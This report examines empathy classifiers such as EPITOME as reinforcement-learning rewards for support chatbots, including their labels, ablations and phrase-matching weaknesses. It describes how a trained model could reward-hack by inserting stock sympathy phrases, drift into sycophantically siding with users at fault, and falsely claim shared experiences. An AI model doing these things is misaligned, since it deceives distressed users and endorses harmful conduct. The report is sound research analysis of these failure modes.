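# Automatic empathy classifiers as rewards in dialogue training

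## What does it mean to reward a dialogue model for empathy?

An empathy reward is a machine-generated score that estimates how empathetic a dialogue model's reply is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. The aim is a model that responds well to people in distress. Demand for such models is large. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than one in eight American adolescents and young adults, and nearly a quarter of American adults, use language models for mental health support.

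Some users describe quarrels in which they behaved badly. A model that replies warmly may comfort them, and it may also tell them that they did nothing wrong. One claim about empathy rewards is that the score doesn't depend on how the user behaved. A second claim is that training on the score makes a model side with users who are at fault. These claims need different evidence, and the first can be true even if the second is false.

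A seeker (the person asking for support) might write, "I screamed at my sister in front of her kids because she was late again. Now she won't answer my calls. I feel horrible." A supporter, human or machine, could answer in at least four ways.

- Reply A: "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful. She was late again, and you had every right to be angry."
- Reply B: "I'm so sorry, that sounds painful. The lateness had worn you down, and now her silence leaves you alone with how it went."
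- Reply C: "It makes sense that you feel horrible, and that another late arrival got to you. Screaming at her in front of her kids was still unfair. What do you want to say to her?"
- Reply D: "You shouldn't have screamed at her in front of her children. Apologise."

### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists usually divide empathy into affective and cognitive empathy. Affective empathy, also called emotional empathy, is an emotional reaction to another person's state, as when a friend hears about the sister and winces. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks and feels, for instance that the unanswered calls now frighten the user more than the quarrel did. In *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) describe affective empathy as automatic and cognitive empathy as controlled. They classified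 48 papers on empathy in language technology. Nineteen rated only affective empathy, with a single label or rating, and eight rated both kinds with several items. Nearly thirty defined empathy vaguely or not at all, so the word "empathy" in a score's name is a poor guide to what the score measures.

Who measures empathy, and at what point in the exchange, also matters. Barrett-Lennard (1981), in *The empathy cycle*, divided an empathic exchange into three phases: the listener inwardly resonates with the speaker, the listener tries to convey that understanding, and the speaker takes it in. Much can be lost between phases. Barrett-Lennard (1993), in *The Phases and Focus of Empathy*, noted that outside judges' ratings of a therapist's empathy had usually correlated only weakly, and sometimes not at all, with ratings by the therapist's clients.

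Expressed empathy is the empathy shown in the words of a reply, regardless of what the writer feels or the reader perceives. Barrett-Lennard did not count words that mirror a client without any inner response behind them. When a language model writes the reply, a machine can score only its words. Perceived empathy is what the recipient reports. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which people often find chatbot responses more empathic than human ones.

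Psychotherapy research gives some reason to distrust any score that mostly measures whether empathic-looking sentences are present. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples covering 6,138 clients and found a correlation of .28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist had read the client. But *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) found virtually no relation, across 43 samples, between effectiveness and counts of one typical empathic behaviour, reflecting a client's meaning back to them. The researchers argue that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client matter more. These are correlations from human therapy and may not carry over to chatbots.

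### Acknowledgment and endorsement

Acknowledging a feeling means telling a person that it is noticeable and understandable, without judging what they did. Endorsing means saying or implying that the person was not in the wrong. "Validating language" is any wording that affirms the user, so it may include acknowledgment, endorsement or both. Replies B and C acknowledge without endorsing, and Reply D does neither. A fifth reply, "She was late, so this one is on her", would endorse without mentioning the user's feelings.

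Reply A is the hard one to classify. Read literally, "you had every right to be angry" defends the anger but not the screaming. In context, though, the sister's lateness is the only fault mentioned, so most readers will think the reply sides with the user. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes grading instructions that make the same distinction. Under them, validating feelings does not by itself affirm an action, but taking the user's side in a conflict does, even when the reply only adopts the user's framing sympathetically.

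Chi and colleagues measured how closely soothing users is related to endorsing their accounts of events. Two language models graded 8,930 replies, all by GPT-5.6, on nine behaviours. Emotional validation, which the rubric limits to feelings, fell into a group with other soothing behaviours, while agreement with the user's account of motives and blame fell into a separate group. The correlation between the groups was .04, so how soothing a reply was barely predicted how much it endorsed the user's account.

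People find endorsement hard to spot. In the same study, lay raters, by majority vote, caught 18 of the 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had marked, and agreement between the trained raters was only .40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The concept may be part of the difficulty, because Chi and colleagues count agreement with any blame the user assigns, including self-blame. Under that rule, reply C might qualify as endorsement because it agrees with someone who already feels horrible. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower test that fits the definition above, counting a reply as endorsement if it says the user is not in the wrong and names no fault of theirs. The study's automated judges applied this test fairly well, labelling as endorsement seven of the 52 warm replies in which a human annotator found the user's fault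 named.

Other definitions don't clearly separate validating feelings from validating actions. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) uses a single category, validation, for recognising, understanding and acknowledging a person's emotions, thoughts and actions. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) restricts validation to feelings and experience, but one of its stock examples is "That makes sense", which a user who has just confessed to screaming at someone can take as validating either the feeling or the screaming.

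### Why therapists accept without approving

Much of the thinking about empathy in counselling goes back to Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who originated client-centred therapy. In *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, Rogers (1946) asked counsellors to accept whatever attitudes a client brought, and added that this acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval". Limits applied only to behaviour, so a child in therapy was free to feel like breaking a window but not to break it.

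Rogers wanted counsellors to accept clients in order to help them change, including in how they treat other people. He argued that clients who feel safe from attack drop their defences and voice attitudes they had previously denied. They then see their own conduct more clearly and choose to behave differently. In his view, clients feel free to do this when they sense that the counsellor understands what they say and does not evaluate it, even by approving. *Parsing the within- and between-therapist positive regard–outcome association in cognitive–behavioral therapy* (2025) notes that therapists' positive regard correlates with patients' improvement, which gives some support for the value of a therapist's positive attitude but does not show which causes which.

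Reply B comes closest to Rogers's method. He told counsellors to refrain from blame, advice and reassurance, which rules out A, D and the middle sentence of C. Later practice is less strict. Guidance from NHS Scotland on treating personality disorder states that validation "does not necessarily imply approval", and gives the example of a man who harmed himself in anger after a friend failed to phone. The therapist tells him that anyone would feel angry if they thought a friend had snubbed them. She then asks how he knew the friend meant it, and whether another way of coping might have been worth trying. Her response is structured like reply C, except that she asks questions where C gives a verdict.

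Even professionals need practice to validate an emotion without condoning the behaviour that comes with it. Most of the 13 staff in *Exploring staff perceptions of the utility of clinician connections* had struggled to validate people who behaved destructively, and said they could do this after an intervention. Empathy was also only one of three conditions in Rogers's later list, which Brodley quotes in *Client-Centered Therapy*: genuineness, acceptance and empathic understanding. A reward for empathy alone leaves out genuineness, the condition that might count against flattering a client.

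### From labelled replies to a trained model

An empathy classifier is a model that predicts how much empathy a reply expresses. To build one, researchers collect messages and replies, and people label each reply, for example as showing no, weak or strong empathy. The researchers typically start with a language model that has already learned English and add a small output layer that produces a probability for each label. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring these probabilities closer to the human labels across the whole collection. The researchers then test the classifier on labelled replies that were not used in training.

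A classifier built this way reproduces the distinctions its annotators drew. If nobody labelled whether the seeker had behaved badly, the classifier isn't trained to take that into account. The labels also shape what it learns in subtler ways. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, trained models on 18 empathy tasks and tested whether learning one task helped with another. How finely a dataset defined empathy and how directly its labels followed from that definition predicted this transfer better than practical features such as dataset size.

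A designer can use the classifier's expected score as the reward. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a given reply. The expected score is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5. The designer could also use the most probable label, or add other terms, such as a penalty for length.

The model in training is the policy. One common way of updating it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy produce several answers to the same user and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less so. Zhang and colleagues ran four conversations with each of 32 simulated users at every step, for 100 steps. That comes to 12,800 scored conversations in one training run, which is why a machine does the scoring. Designers usually also subtract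 a penalty for drifting from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's words have changed. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.01.

As an invented example, suppose that of the four replies, A and B each score 1.7, C scores 1.5 and D scores 0.3. The average is 1.3, so the update favours A and B equally (+0.4), favours C a little (+0.2) and strongly disfavours D (−1.0). Because the score does not distinguish siding with the user from sympathising with them, training does not push the model from B towards A. If A instead scored 1.9, perhaps because annotators liked replies that took the seeker's side, its advantage would be +0.55 against +0.35 for B. Over thousands of updates, a small, steady gap like this can change how the model talks. A score that does not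 depend on the user's conduct will therefore produce a model that takes sides only if endorsing replies also tend to score higher.

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. The model doesn't need to intend this. The score is the only information the update contains about a reply, so any feature that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not it helps anyone, and a quality the score omits can be lost if dropping it raises the score. A simple example is a model that opens every reply with "I'm sorry to hear that" because the phrase scores well.

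The outcome also depends on the replies that the policy already tends to produce, since training can only strengthen those, and they often endorse the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, on average, existing AI models affirmed the user's actions in 51% of conflict posts where human readers had not. Few replies in Zhang and colleagues' training conversations challenged the user, so their reward could rarely reinforce candour.

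### Five kinds of score

Designers have built empathy rewards from five main kinds of score. Reply labels come from a classifier trained on human judgments, such as ratings made under EPITOME, a 2020 framework that scores a reply from 0 to 2 on each of emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. Emotion-recognition scores measure whether the model identified or matched the user's emotion. Counselling codes classify what a reply does, such as asking an open question or reflecting a feeling. They use schemes from motivational interviewing, a method that draws out a client's own reasons for change. User-mood scores come from a simulated user, a language model that plays a person seeking support and reports how each reply makes that person feel. Language-model judges grade replies against written criteria. For example, *EmoTrace* (2026) has a rubric for cognitive empathy that gives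 0 points for failing to identify the seeker's emotional state and more for deeper understanding.

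## What do EPITOME's labels record, and what do they leave out?

Sharma, Miner and colleagues introduced EPITOME in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020). They wanted software that could show peer supporters, the untrained people who answer strangers' messages on mental health forums, where a reply expressed empathy and where it fell short. Most existing empathy scales came from face-to-face settings, where conversations are long and tone of voice matters, so the researchers worked with clinical psychologists to adapt those scales to single written replies.

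The framework covers three things a reply can do, which the researchers call mechanisms. In an emotional reaction, the supporter expresses warmth, compassion or concern. In an interpretation, the supporter communicates an understanding of what the seeker feels or has been through. In an exploration, the supporter asks about feelings and experiences the seeker left unstated. Annotators grade each mechanism as absent (0), weak (1) or strong (2). The paper's example replies all answer the same post, "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

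| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Strong replies name a feeling or an experience, while weak ones only hint at one or stay general. Supporters can also earn a 2 for interpretation by describing a similar experience of their own. The three grades add up to a total between 0 and 6.

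Replies score 0 if they only give advice ("Try talking to friends"), only state facts, or are abusive. The researchers say this is consistent with existing empathy scales. Advice doesn't lower the score of a reply that also expresses sympathy, because annotators grade only the three mechanisms.

### The labelled replies

The replies came from TalkLife, a large peer-support network, and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Eight freelancers labelled 10,143 pairs of a post and a reply, 7,062 of them from TalkLife. Each freelancer first had a training call and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts. They also highlighted a rationale for each label, meaning the words that justified it. For example, the first sentence of "That must be terrible! I'm here for you" is the rationale for a strong interpretation.

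Pairs of annotators agreed with an average kappa of 0.69, a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Earlier researchers reached about 0.60 when labelling empathy in face-to-face therapy.

Experts agreed less on some of the same questions. For *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three specialists in empathic communication relabel a sample of the Reddit pairs. Median agreement between experts was 0.76 for explorations, 0.53 for emotional reactions and 0.29 for interpretations. The original annotators found strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations, and the experts in 20%. In one case, the annotator treated "I reconnected with an old friend" as strong evidence of understanding, while the experts gave the reply a 1 based on a different phrase, "Being alone is difficult".

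These results don't necessarily conflict. The 0.69 figure averages over all three mechanisms and comes from people who had learned the same conventions from the same trainers. The experts had little or no training in this rubric, and Kumar and colleagues blame its unclear definitions for the low agreement. Still, understanding is harder to recognise than a question, and a classifier trained on the original labels will learn a generous standard for what counts as understanding.

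### How the classifier works

The classifier starts from RoBERTa, a language model that converts each word of a text into 768 numbers representing that word in context. Sharma and colleagues used two copies, one for the seeker's post and one for the reply. They first trained each copy further on millions of TalkLife messages.

An attention step then links the reply to the post. For each word in the reply, the model calculates how closely its numbers match those of every word in the post. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, takes the weighted average of the post's words, and adds that average to the reply word's own numbers. If R stands for the reply's numbers and S for the post's, the result is

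H = R + softmax(R Sᵀ / √768) S.

The word "terrifying" in a reply can therefore carry information about an anxiety attack mentioned in the post. One output layer converts H into probabilities for the three levels, none, weak and strong. A second layer marks each word of the reply as part of the rationale or not. Training minimises the error on the level plus half the error on the rationale. The researchers trained a separate model for each mechanism.

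This design gives the model the post as input, but the post may have little effect on its predictions. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers withheld the post, and Lee and colleagues reported in 2023 that empathy classifiers tend not to use it.

The table shows the share of human labels at each level across both sources, and then the classifier's results on replies it had not seen in training.

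| Mechanism | None | Weak | Strong | Accuracy, TalkLife / Reddit | Macro-F1, TalkLife / Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 56% | 38% | 6% | 79.9% / 79.4% | 74.3 / 74.5 |
| Interpretations | 71% | 3% | 26% | 87.5% / 84.0% | 67.5 / 62.6 |
| Explorations | 76% | 9% | 15% | 86.9% / 92.6% | 73.5 / 72.6 |

Accuracy overstates performance here because most replies lack any given mechanism. Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores of the three levels equally. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of that level that were right with the share of true cases it found. A recurrent network, one of the simpler models compared, reached 73.4% accuracy on TalkLife explorations with a macro-F1 of 28.2. Labelling every reply "none" would produce the same two figures. The RoBERTa classifier does far better, but its macro-F1 is lower for interpretations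 than for the other two mechanisms on both platforms.

The weak level of interpretation is probably part of the problem. Only 293 of the 10,143 replies are labeled as weak interpretation, while 2,672 are labeled as strong. The annotation form asked whether a reply communicated understanding, yes or no, and then in what manner, whereas the other two questions offered a weak and a strong "yes". A reply that shows any understanding therefore usually gets the top interpretation score.

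The researchers also found that the classifier sometimes missed a short expression of sympathy, such as "Sorry to hear that!", in a reply that was mostly instructions. It labelled some general reassurances, such as "You are not alone", as strong interpretations, and it confused offers to talk with questions about the seeker's feelings. If the classifier were used as a reward, the first error would lower the score of a supporter who offers brief sympathy and then says at length what the seeker should do differently.

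### What seekers liked

Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges about significant mental health problems. The average total score was 1.09 out of 6. As supporters gained experience, their emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, and the other two mechanisms barely changed.

Seekers responded well to high-scoring replies. Replies with strong expressions of empathy drew 45% more likes from seekers than replies with none. Seekers were also 79% more likely to follow a supporter within a day if the reply had scored at least 1. The exception was strong explorations, which drew 44% fewer likes than replies without any exploration, but 47% more replies.

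The likes are useful evidence because they come from the seekers, whom the annotators never consulted. They suggest that the score reflects something seekers notice and appreciate, but they don't show that empathy caused the appreciation, since warmer supporters may also write longer replies or already know the seeker. The result for explorations shows that a like measures only one kind of response. Someone who receives a good question may answer it instead of liking it, so a designer who weighted the mechanisms by likes would train a model to stop asking questions.

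Likes are even less informative about conflicts. If the user who screamed at her sister had liked Reply A, it might have been because the reply comforted her or because it blamed her sister. The like would not reflect the sister's opinion, and we could not tell from it whether the user called the next day to apologise.

Satisfaction with a response can diverge from how sympathetic it seems. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* (Xu and Jiang, 2024) had raters judge 1,833 customer-service conversations as if they were the customer. Satisfaction correlated at .58 with how helpful the representative seemed and at only .10 with how sympathetic. When representatives expressed sympathy, raters perceived more of it (3.48 against 3.04 on a five-point scale) but were not significantly more satisfied. People with a billing problem may want different things from people in distress,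 so the finding is a reason for caution about using empathy classifiers as rewards but doesn't rule them out.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot over six weeks. The participants struggled to tell the empathetic versions from the one instructed not to be empathetic, and they often rated the unempathetic one as more engaging and useful. Yet the more empathetic versions were associated with a larger average increase in steps. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the study suggests that users' ratings can favor a chatbot that helps them less.

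The average total is 1.09, and human supporters seldom score 5 or 6, but a model trained with reinforcement learning to maximise the total will soon write replies that do. The classifier's training data contained few such replies, and its published accuracy mostly describes how well it sorts ordinary ones. An early study by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the total is easy to raise. Three computer science students with no counselling training rewrote low-scoring replies using feedback that suggested phrases such as "This must be terrible", and raised the average from 0.8 to 3.0. The students found the feedback fairly useful, but Sharma and colleagues measured success by the score itself. PARTNER, a later system that rewrites supporters' replies, included a classifier of this kind in its reward.

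### Scoring the replies about the sister

The table below applies the rubric to replies to the message from the user who screamed at her sister. This report's author assigned the scores, not trained annotators or the classifier. The last row is the reply that blames the sister without mentioning anyone's feelings.

| Reply | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
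| A: sympathises and takes the user's side | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B: sympathises without taking sides | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C: acknowledges feelings and criticises the screaming | 0–1 | 2 | 0–1 | 2–4 |
| D: criticises and tells the user to apologise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "She was late, so this one is on her" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replies A and B open with "I'm so sorry", which states the supporter's feeling. They go on to say "that sounds awful" or "that sounds painful", which is similar to the paper's "This must be terrifying". Neither asks a question. Reply C is harder to score. "It makes sense that you feel horrible" names the user's feeling, but it may or may not hint at the supporter's concern. "What do you want to say to her?" asks about a plan more than an experience.

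Endorsement alone adds no points, as the last row shows, and it doesn't lower the score, since A scores the same as B. Criticism doesn't lower the score either. Reply C would get the same grades without the sentence calling the screaming unfair, and it scores below A and B because it lacks "I'm so sorry". The rubric also gives a 6 to this longer reply: "I'm so sorry. You must feel ashamed. Screaming at her was wrong. Are you afraid she'll stop speaking to you?" The score is still 6 if "Screaming at her was wrong" is replaced with "She had it coming".

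So a model could get full marks while being candid about the user's fault, but candour alone would score nothing. Reply D gets the same 0 as an insult, whether it is what the user needs to hear or needlessly harsh. A designer who relies on this score alone cannot reward a model for correcting the user when the situation calls for it.

The rubric's neutrality also depends on how people word their replies. "You had every right to be angry" endorses the user and names a feeling, so an annotator might well credit it as an interpretation. "You shouldn't have screamed" names no feeling. If people usually mention emotions when they take someone's side but not when they criticise them, siding with the user will score higher on average, even though no rule favours it. Sharma and colleagues did not test for this.

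Researchers now often give EPITOME to a language model as written instructions, and some versions may favor agreeing with the user more than the original rubric does. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) stays close to the original and rates an interpretation as strong if it specifies the client's feelings or relates similar experiences. *REALTALK* (2025) reserves the top grade for a reply that shows deep understanding "and validation of the seeker's feelings or experiences". Validating an experience could mean accepting the user's whole account of the quarrel, which goes beyond acknowledging their feelings. Under that wording, Reply A deserves a 2 more than Reply C does. Two projects can therefore both report EPITOME scores but reward different kinds of reply.

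### What no label covers

Nobody checked whether the supporters had understood the seekers correctly. On the annotation form, "conjectures or speculations" about the seeker's feelings counted as interpretation, and the annotators had only the post to judge those feelings by. "You must be furious with her" and "You must feel ashamed" would both get a 2, although the user wrote that she felt horrible. The difference matters because guessing fury turns the conversation back to the sister's lateness, while guessing shame turns it to the screaming.

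Psychologists call the missing quality empathic accuracy, meaning how closely an observer's inferences match what the other person actually thinks and feels. They measure it by asking that person and comparing the answers with the observer's inferences. In their 2022 review of empathy in language technology, Lahnala and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody in the field had tried this. They also argued that first-person reports are more accurate than outside annotators' judgments.

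EPITOME also has no label for truthfulness. One student in the feedback trial rewrote a suggestion to meditate as a reply that began by saying they had struggled with the same thing. The rubric rewards that sentence whether or not it is true. A language model has never had an anxiety attack, so training it to claim one for a higher score teaches it to lie.

The annotators also never judged the seeker's conduct. For each pair, they answered one question about whether the post concerned mental health, which the researchers used to discard unrelated posts, and three about the mechanisms. Because of that filter, confessions of bad behaviour probably make up a small part of the data. The labels could still vary with conduct indirectly, for instance if supporters wrote more coldly to people who admitted hurting someone, but no label trains the classifier to take the conduct itself into account.

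EPITOME's labels also don't record whether a reply is fair to people outside the conversation, such as the sister and her children, who appear only in the user's account. Empathy with one person can work against others. In their review, Lahnala and colleagues cite research in which empathy fuels hostility towards people outside the group, and they warn against assuming that a more empathetic system must be good for society.

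Finally, the labels describe the empathy a reply expresses, which may differ from what the seeker perceives. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that asking distressed people to rate the replies they receive is difficult and ethically risky. They defend their choice by citing psychotherapy research that links expressed empathy with good outcomes. That link is modest, and Elliott and colleagues found almost no link between outcomes and simple counts of empathic reflections. An EPITOME total is closer to such a count than to a judgment of how well a therapist responds to a particular client.

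Expert labels may make the reward more consistent without bringing it closer to what seekers feel. Kumar and colleagues studied a separate dataset in which seekers themselves had rated the replies. On six measures of perceived empathy, median agreement with the seekers was .33 for crowdworkers and .11 for experts. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers and seekers both rate too generously, which would inflate the agreement between them.

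### EPITOME among other definitions of empathy

Some of these omissions are specific to EPITOME, and others are common across the field. In many of the systems that Lahnala and colleagues reviewed in 2022, empathy consists of detecting the user's emotion and answering in a matching tone. By contrast, EPITOME is one of the few works in the review whose annotations cover both emotional and cognitive empathy with several separate items, and the reviewers cite it as an example of a thorough definition based on theory.

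They also recommend that researchers put less effort into systems that generate empathetic replies and more into systems that help people such as clinicians learn to communicate. EPITOME's original purpose, giving feedback to human supporters, fits that recommendation. A supporter can ignore a low score if they think the seeker needed blunt advice. Reinforcement learning would still train a policy to avoid that low score, so a rubric that works as a prompt for reflection may work badly as the only thing a model is trained to maximise.

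*The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, a 2025 paper by Lahnala and colleagues, compares empathy tasks. Two of the researchers gave EPITOME 3 out of 5 both for the detail of its definition and for how directly its labels follow from it. They grouped its three tasks under "abstraction" because an outside reader reduces each aspect of empathy to none, weak or strong. Tasks in the "direct" group have labels that match their definitions more closely, such as labels for particular counselling behaviours or a reader's own reported concern for someone in the news.

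In Lahnala and colleagues' transfer tests, training a model on another empathy task first never significantly improved its performance on any task in the abstraction group, which includes EPITOME's three. This is weak evidence against EPITOME in particular, since significant gains were rare across all the tests. Still, it means a designer can't assume that a model with a high EPITOME score will also do well under a different definition of empathy. Lahnala and colleagues suggest that researchers ask whether "empathy" is the right name for what they measure. A more literal description of what EPITOME measures would be stated warmth, stated understanding and questions about feelings.

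Other datasets in the comparison cover responsibility or judgment, so leaving them out of EPITOME was a choice. One taxonomy of questions in empathetic conversations includes labels for moralising and for passing judgment, though each applies to less than 1% of the questions. A dataset of condolences on Reddit draws on a theory in which empathising includes appraising who was responsible for the situation. Its annotators gave a single rating from 1 to 5 for how well the reply's view of the situation matched the seeker's, considering responsibility and five other aspects.

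As a reward, that rating could be worse than having no label for responsibility, as in EPITOME, because it would favour replies that endorse the seeker's own view of who was at fault. A seeker who blames her sister would get the best match from a reply that also blames the sister, whatever had really happened. The user in the example, who already feels horrible, might get a better match from a reply that agrees she was partly to blame.

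## Do empathy classifiers take account of what the reply is answering?

A classifier that ignores the seeker's message has no information about what the seeker did unless the reply mentions it. "I'm so sorry, that sounds painful" could be a reply to a seeker who screamed at her sister or to one whose sister screamed at her, and the reply alone doesn't show which. EPITOME's classifier takes the seeker's message as an input, and several researchers have tested how much that message affects the score.

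### Removing the seeker's post

Sharma and colleagues ran the first test themselves in an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of a model, retrain it and measure the loss in performance. One version predicted each level from the reply alone, without the seeker's post. The table gives its results after those of the full classifier.

| Mechanism | Accuracy, TalkLife | Macro-F1, TalkLife | Accuracy, Reddit | Macro-F1, Reddit |
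|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 79.93 → 79.37 | 74.29 → 73.52 | 79.43 → 79.15 | 74.46 → 71.47 |
| Interpretations | 87.50 → 86.04 | 67.46 → 63.23 | 84.04 → 83.57 | 62.60 → 62.41 |
| Explorations | 86.92 → 86.16 | 73.47 → 70.80 | 92.61 → 91.67 | 72.58 → 64.59 |

Without the post, accuracy never falls by more than 1.5 points. Macro-F1 falls further in places, most of all for explorations on Reddit, where it drops 8 points. That drop is only limited evidence that the post matters for judging questions, because the Reddit test set holds only about 20 weak explorations, which count for a third of the score, so a few errors can change it a lot. The fall in accuracy there amounts to about six replies. The other ablations lower macro-F1 by about as much, to 64.44 without the rationale training and to 65.26 without the extra training on TalkLife messages. For interpretations, removing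 the post lowers macro-F1 by 4 points on TalkLife and by almost nothing on Reddit.

Giving a classifier the post can make it perform worse. When Sharma and colleagues kept the post but replaced the attention step with a simpler way of combining it with the reply, macro-F1 for emotional reactions on Reddit fell to 52.66, far below the score of the version with no post.

Sharma and colleagues nevertheless count the post and the attention step among their most useful components, mainly because both help the classifier mark the words that justify each label. On Reddit, word-level F1 for emotional reactions drops from 53.57 to 45.87 without the post. A designer who uses the predicted level as a reward benefits little from this improvement, since the marked words aren't part of the reward.

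The errors that Sharma and colleagues describe also concern the wording of replies, such as when the classifier overlooks brief sympathy among instructions. They list no case in which the classifier misunderstood the post the reply was answering.

The ablation shows that the reply alone is nearly enough to predict the human labels, but the full classifier could still use the post whenever it matters. On a support forum, almost everyone who writes "I'm so sorry" is answering someone in distress, so the post rarely changes the right label, and training does little to make the classifier use it. To find out how the classifier handles replies that don't fit the post, researchers would have to test it on mismatched pairs.

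### A classifier that never receives the message

In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a deliberately simple system with no access to the seeker's post and compared it with EPITOME's classifier on the Reddit data.

The system consists of three "micromodels", one for each mechanism. Each micromodel stores a set of seed phrases, taken from the words that EPITOME's annotators had highlighted as rationales in the training data. To score a reply, it splits the reply into sentences and uses a language model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then compares every sentence with every seed and keeps the highest similarity:

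M(R) = the maximum of sim(r, z), over all sentences r in the reply R and all seeds z.

The seeker's post doesn't appear in the formula. A reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" gets a high value from the emotional-reaction micromodel because "I'm sorry" is one of that micromodel's seeds. A small classifier then turns the three similarity values into a predicted level of none, weak or strong. The system marks as a rationale every sentence whose similarity to at least one seed exceeds 0.7.

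Each cell below gives the micromodels' result, then that of EPITOME's classifier, then that of a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

| Measure | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.3 / 79.4 / 66.4 | 92.7 / 84.0 / 54.6 | 95.3 / 92.6 / 83.9 |
| Macro-F1 | 59.5 / 74.5 / 26.6 | 62.7 / 62.6 / 23.5 | 61.5 / 72.6 / 30.4 |
| Rationale F1, by word | 70.3 / 53.6 / 67.0 | 54.9 / 57.4 / 54.9 | 86.9 / 71.6 / 84.5 |
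| Rationale F1, by passage | 69.1 / 64.8 / 67.0 | 54.1 / 55.9 / 54.9 | 86.6 / 84.5 / 84.5 |

The micromodels are more accurate for all three mechanisms, but their macro-F1 is 15 points lower for emotional reactions and 11 points lower for explorations, probably because they miss the rarer levels. They don't use the post, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap in emotional reactions, since Sharma and colleagues' version without the post still reached 71.5. Matching whole sentences to seed phrases is a cruder method than training a large language model on the replies.

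Lee and colleagues also cut the number of seeds per mechanism from hundreds to very few. For some mechanisms, three seeds were enough to match or beat EPITOME's classifier at marking rationales. The three for emotional reactions were "I know how you feel", "I'm sorry" and "I feel you". For interpretations they were "I feel the same way", "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel", and for explorations "Why?", "What happened?" and "Why do you feel like that?"

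This result is fairly weak evidence. The baseline in the table, which presumably marks no words, also beats EPITOME's classifier at marking rationales for emotional reactions, because most replies contain no such rationales. The full micromodels improve on that baseline by only two or three points for emotional reactions and explorations, and not at all for interpretations. Lee and colleagues add that they picked the surviving seeds by how often each was triggered in the test data, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The accuracy figures are better evidence that a system can reproduce most EPITOME labels without knowing what the reply was answering.

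### Inserting sympathy where it makes no sense

The second experiment tested EPITOME's classifier directly. Lee and colleagues took 1,000 random conversations from PersonaChat, a collection of small talk, and 1,000 from a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. They inserted one of the three seed phrases into each reply, so a question about a software fault might get an answer containing "I know how you feel". They considered the resulting dialogues mostly nonsensical and not empathetic. The table shows how many of each 1,000 the classifier labelled as containing the mechanism.

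| Mechanism | PersonaChat | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 997 | 992 |
| Explorations | 969 | 994 |
| Interpretations, any of the three phrases | 695 | 444 |
| Interpretations, always "I feel the same way" | 990 | 989 |

For emotional reactions, the phrase decided the label almost every time. The label for interpretations also depended a lot on the phrase, as the last row shows. If Lee and colleagues used the three phrases equally often, the two that claim to know or understand how the person feels would have received the interpretation label in about 55% of the PersonaChat dialogues and 17% of the Ubuntu ones.

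EPITOME's rubric may explain part of this. It treats "I understand how you feel" as a weak interpretation, a level with so few training examples that the classifier may never have learned it properly. But that wouldn't explain why the same phrases did so much worse in technical support than in small talk. The surrounding text must have affected the prediction, though this could have been the message being answered or the rest of the reply, since both differed between the two collections.

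The classifier's labels may be correct, since "I'm sorry" arguably expresses concern even in a conversation about software. Nobody relabelled the altered dialogues under the rubric, so the number of true errors is unknown. Lee and colleagues also don't report how many dialogues earned the labels before the insertion. Small talk is full of questions, so some of the 969 explorations may have been labelled that way without the inserted phrase. This is a less likely explanation for the emotional reactions, because few people express compassion while discussing an operating system.

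Lee and colleagues suggest a sharper kind of example, in which the seeker's message reverses the meaning of the reply. If a seeker writes "I got promoted!" and the supporter answers "That's terrible, I'm sorry," a classifier that goes by wording would label the reply compassionate, though an annotator would hardly do so.

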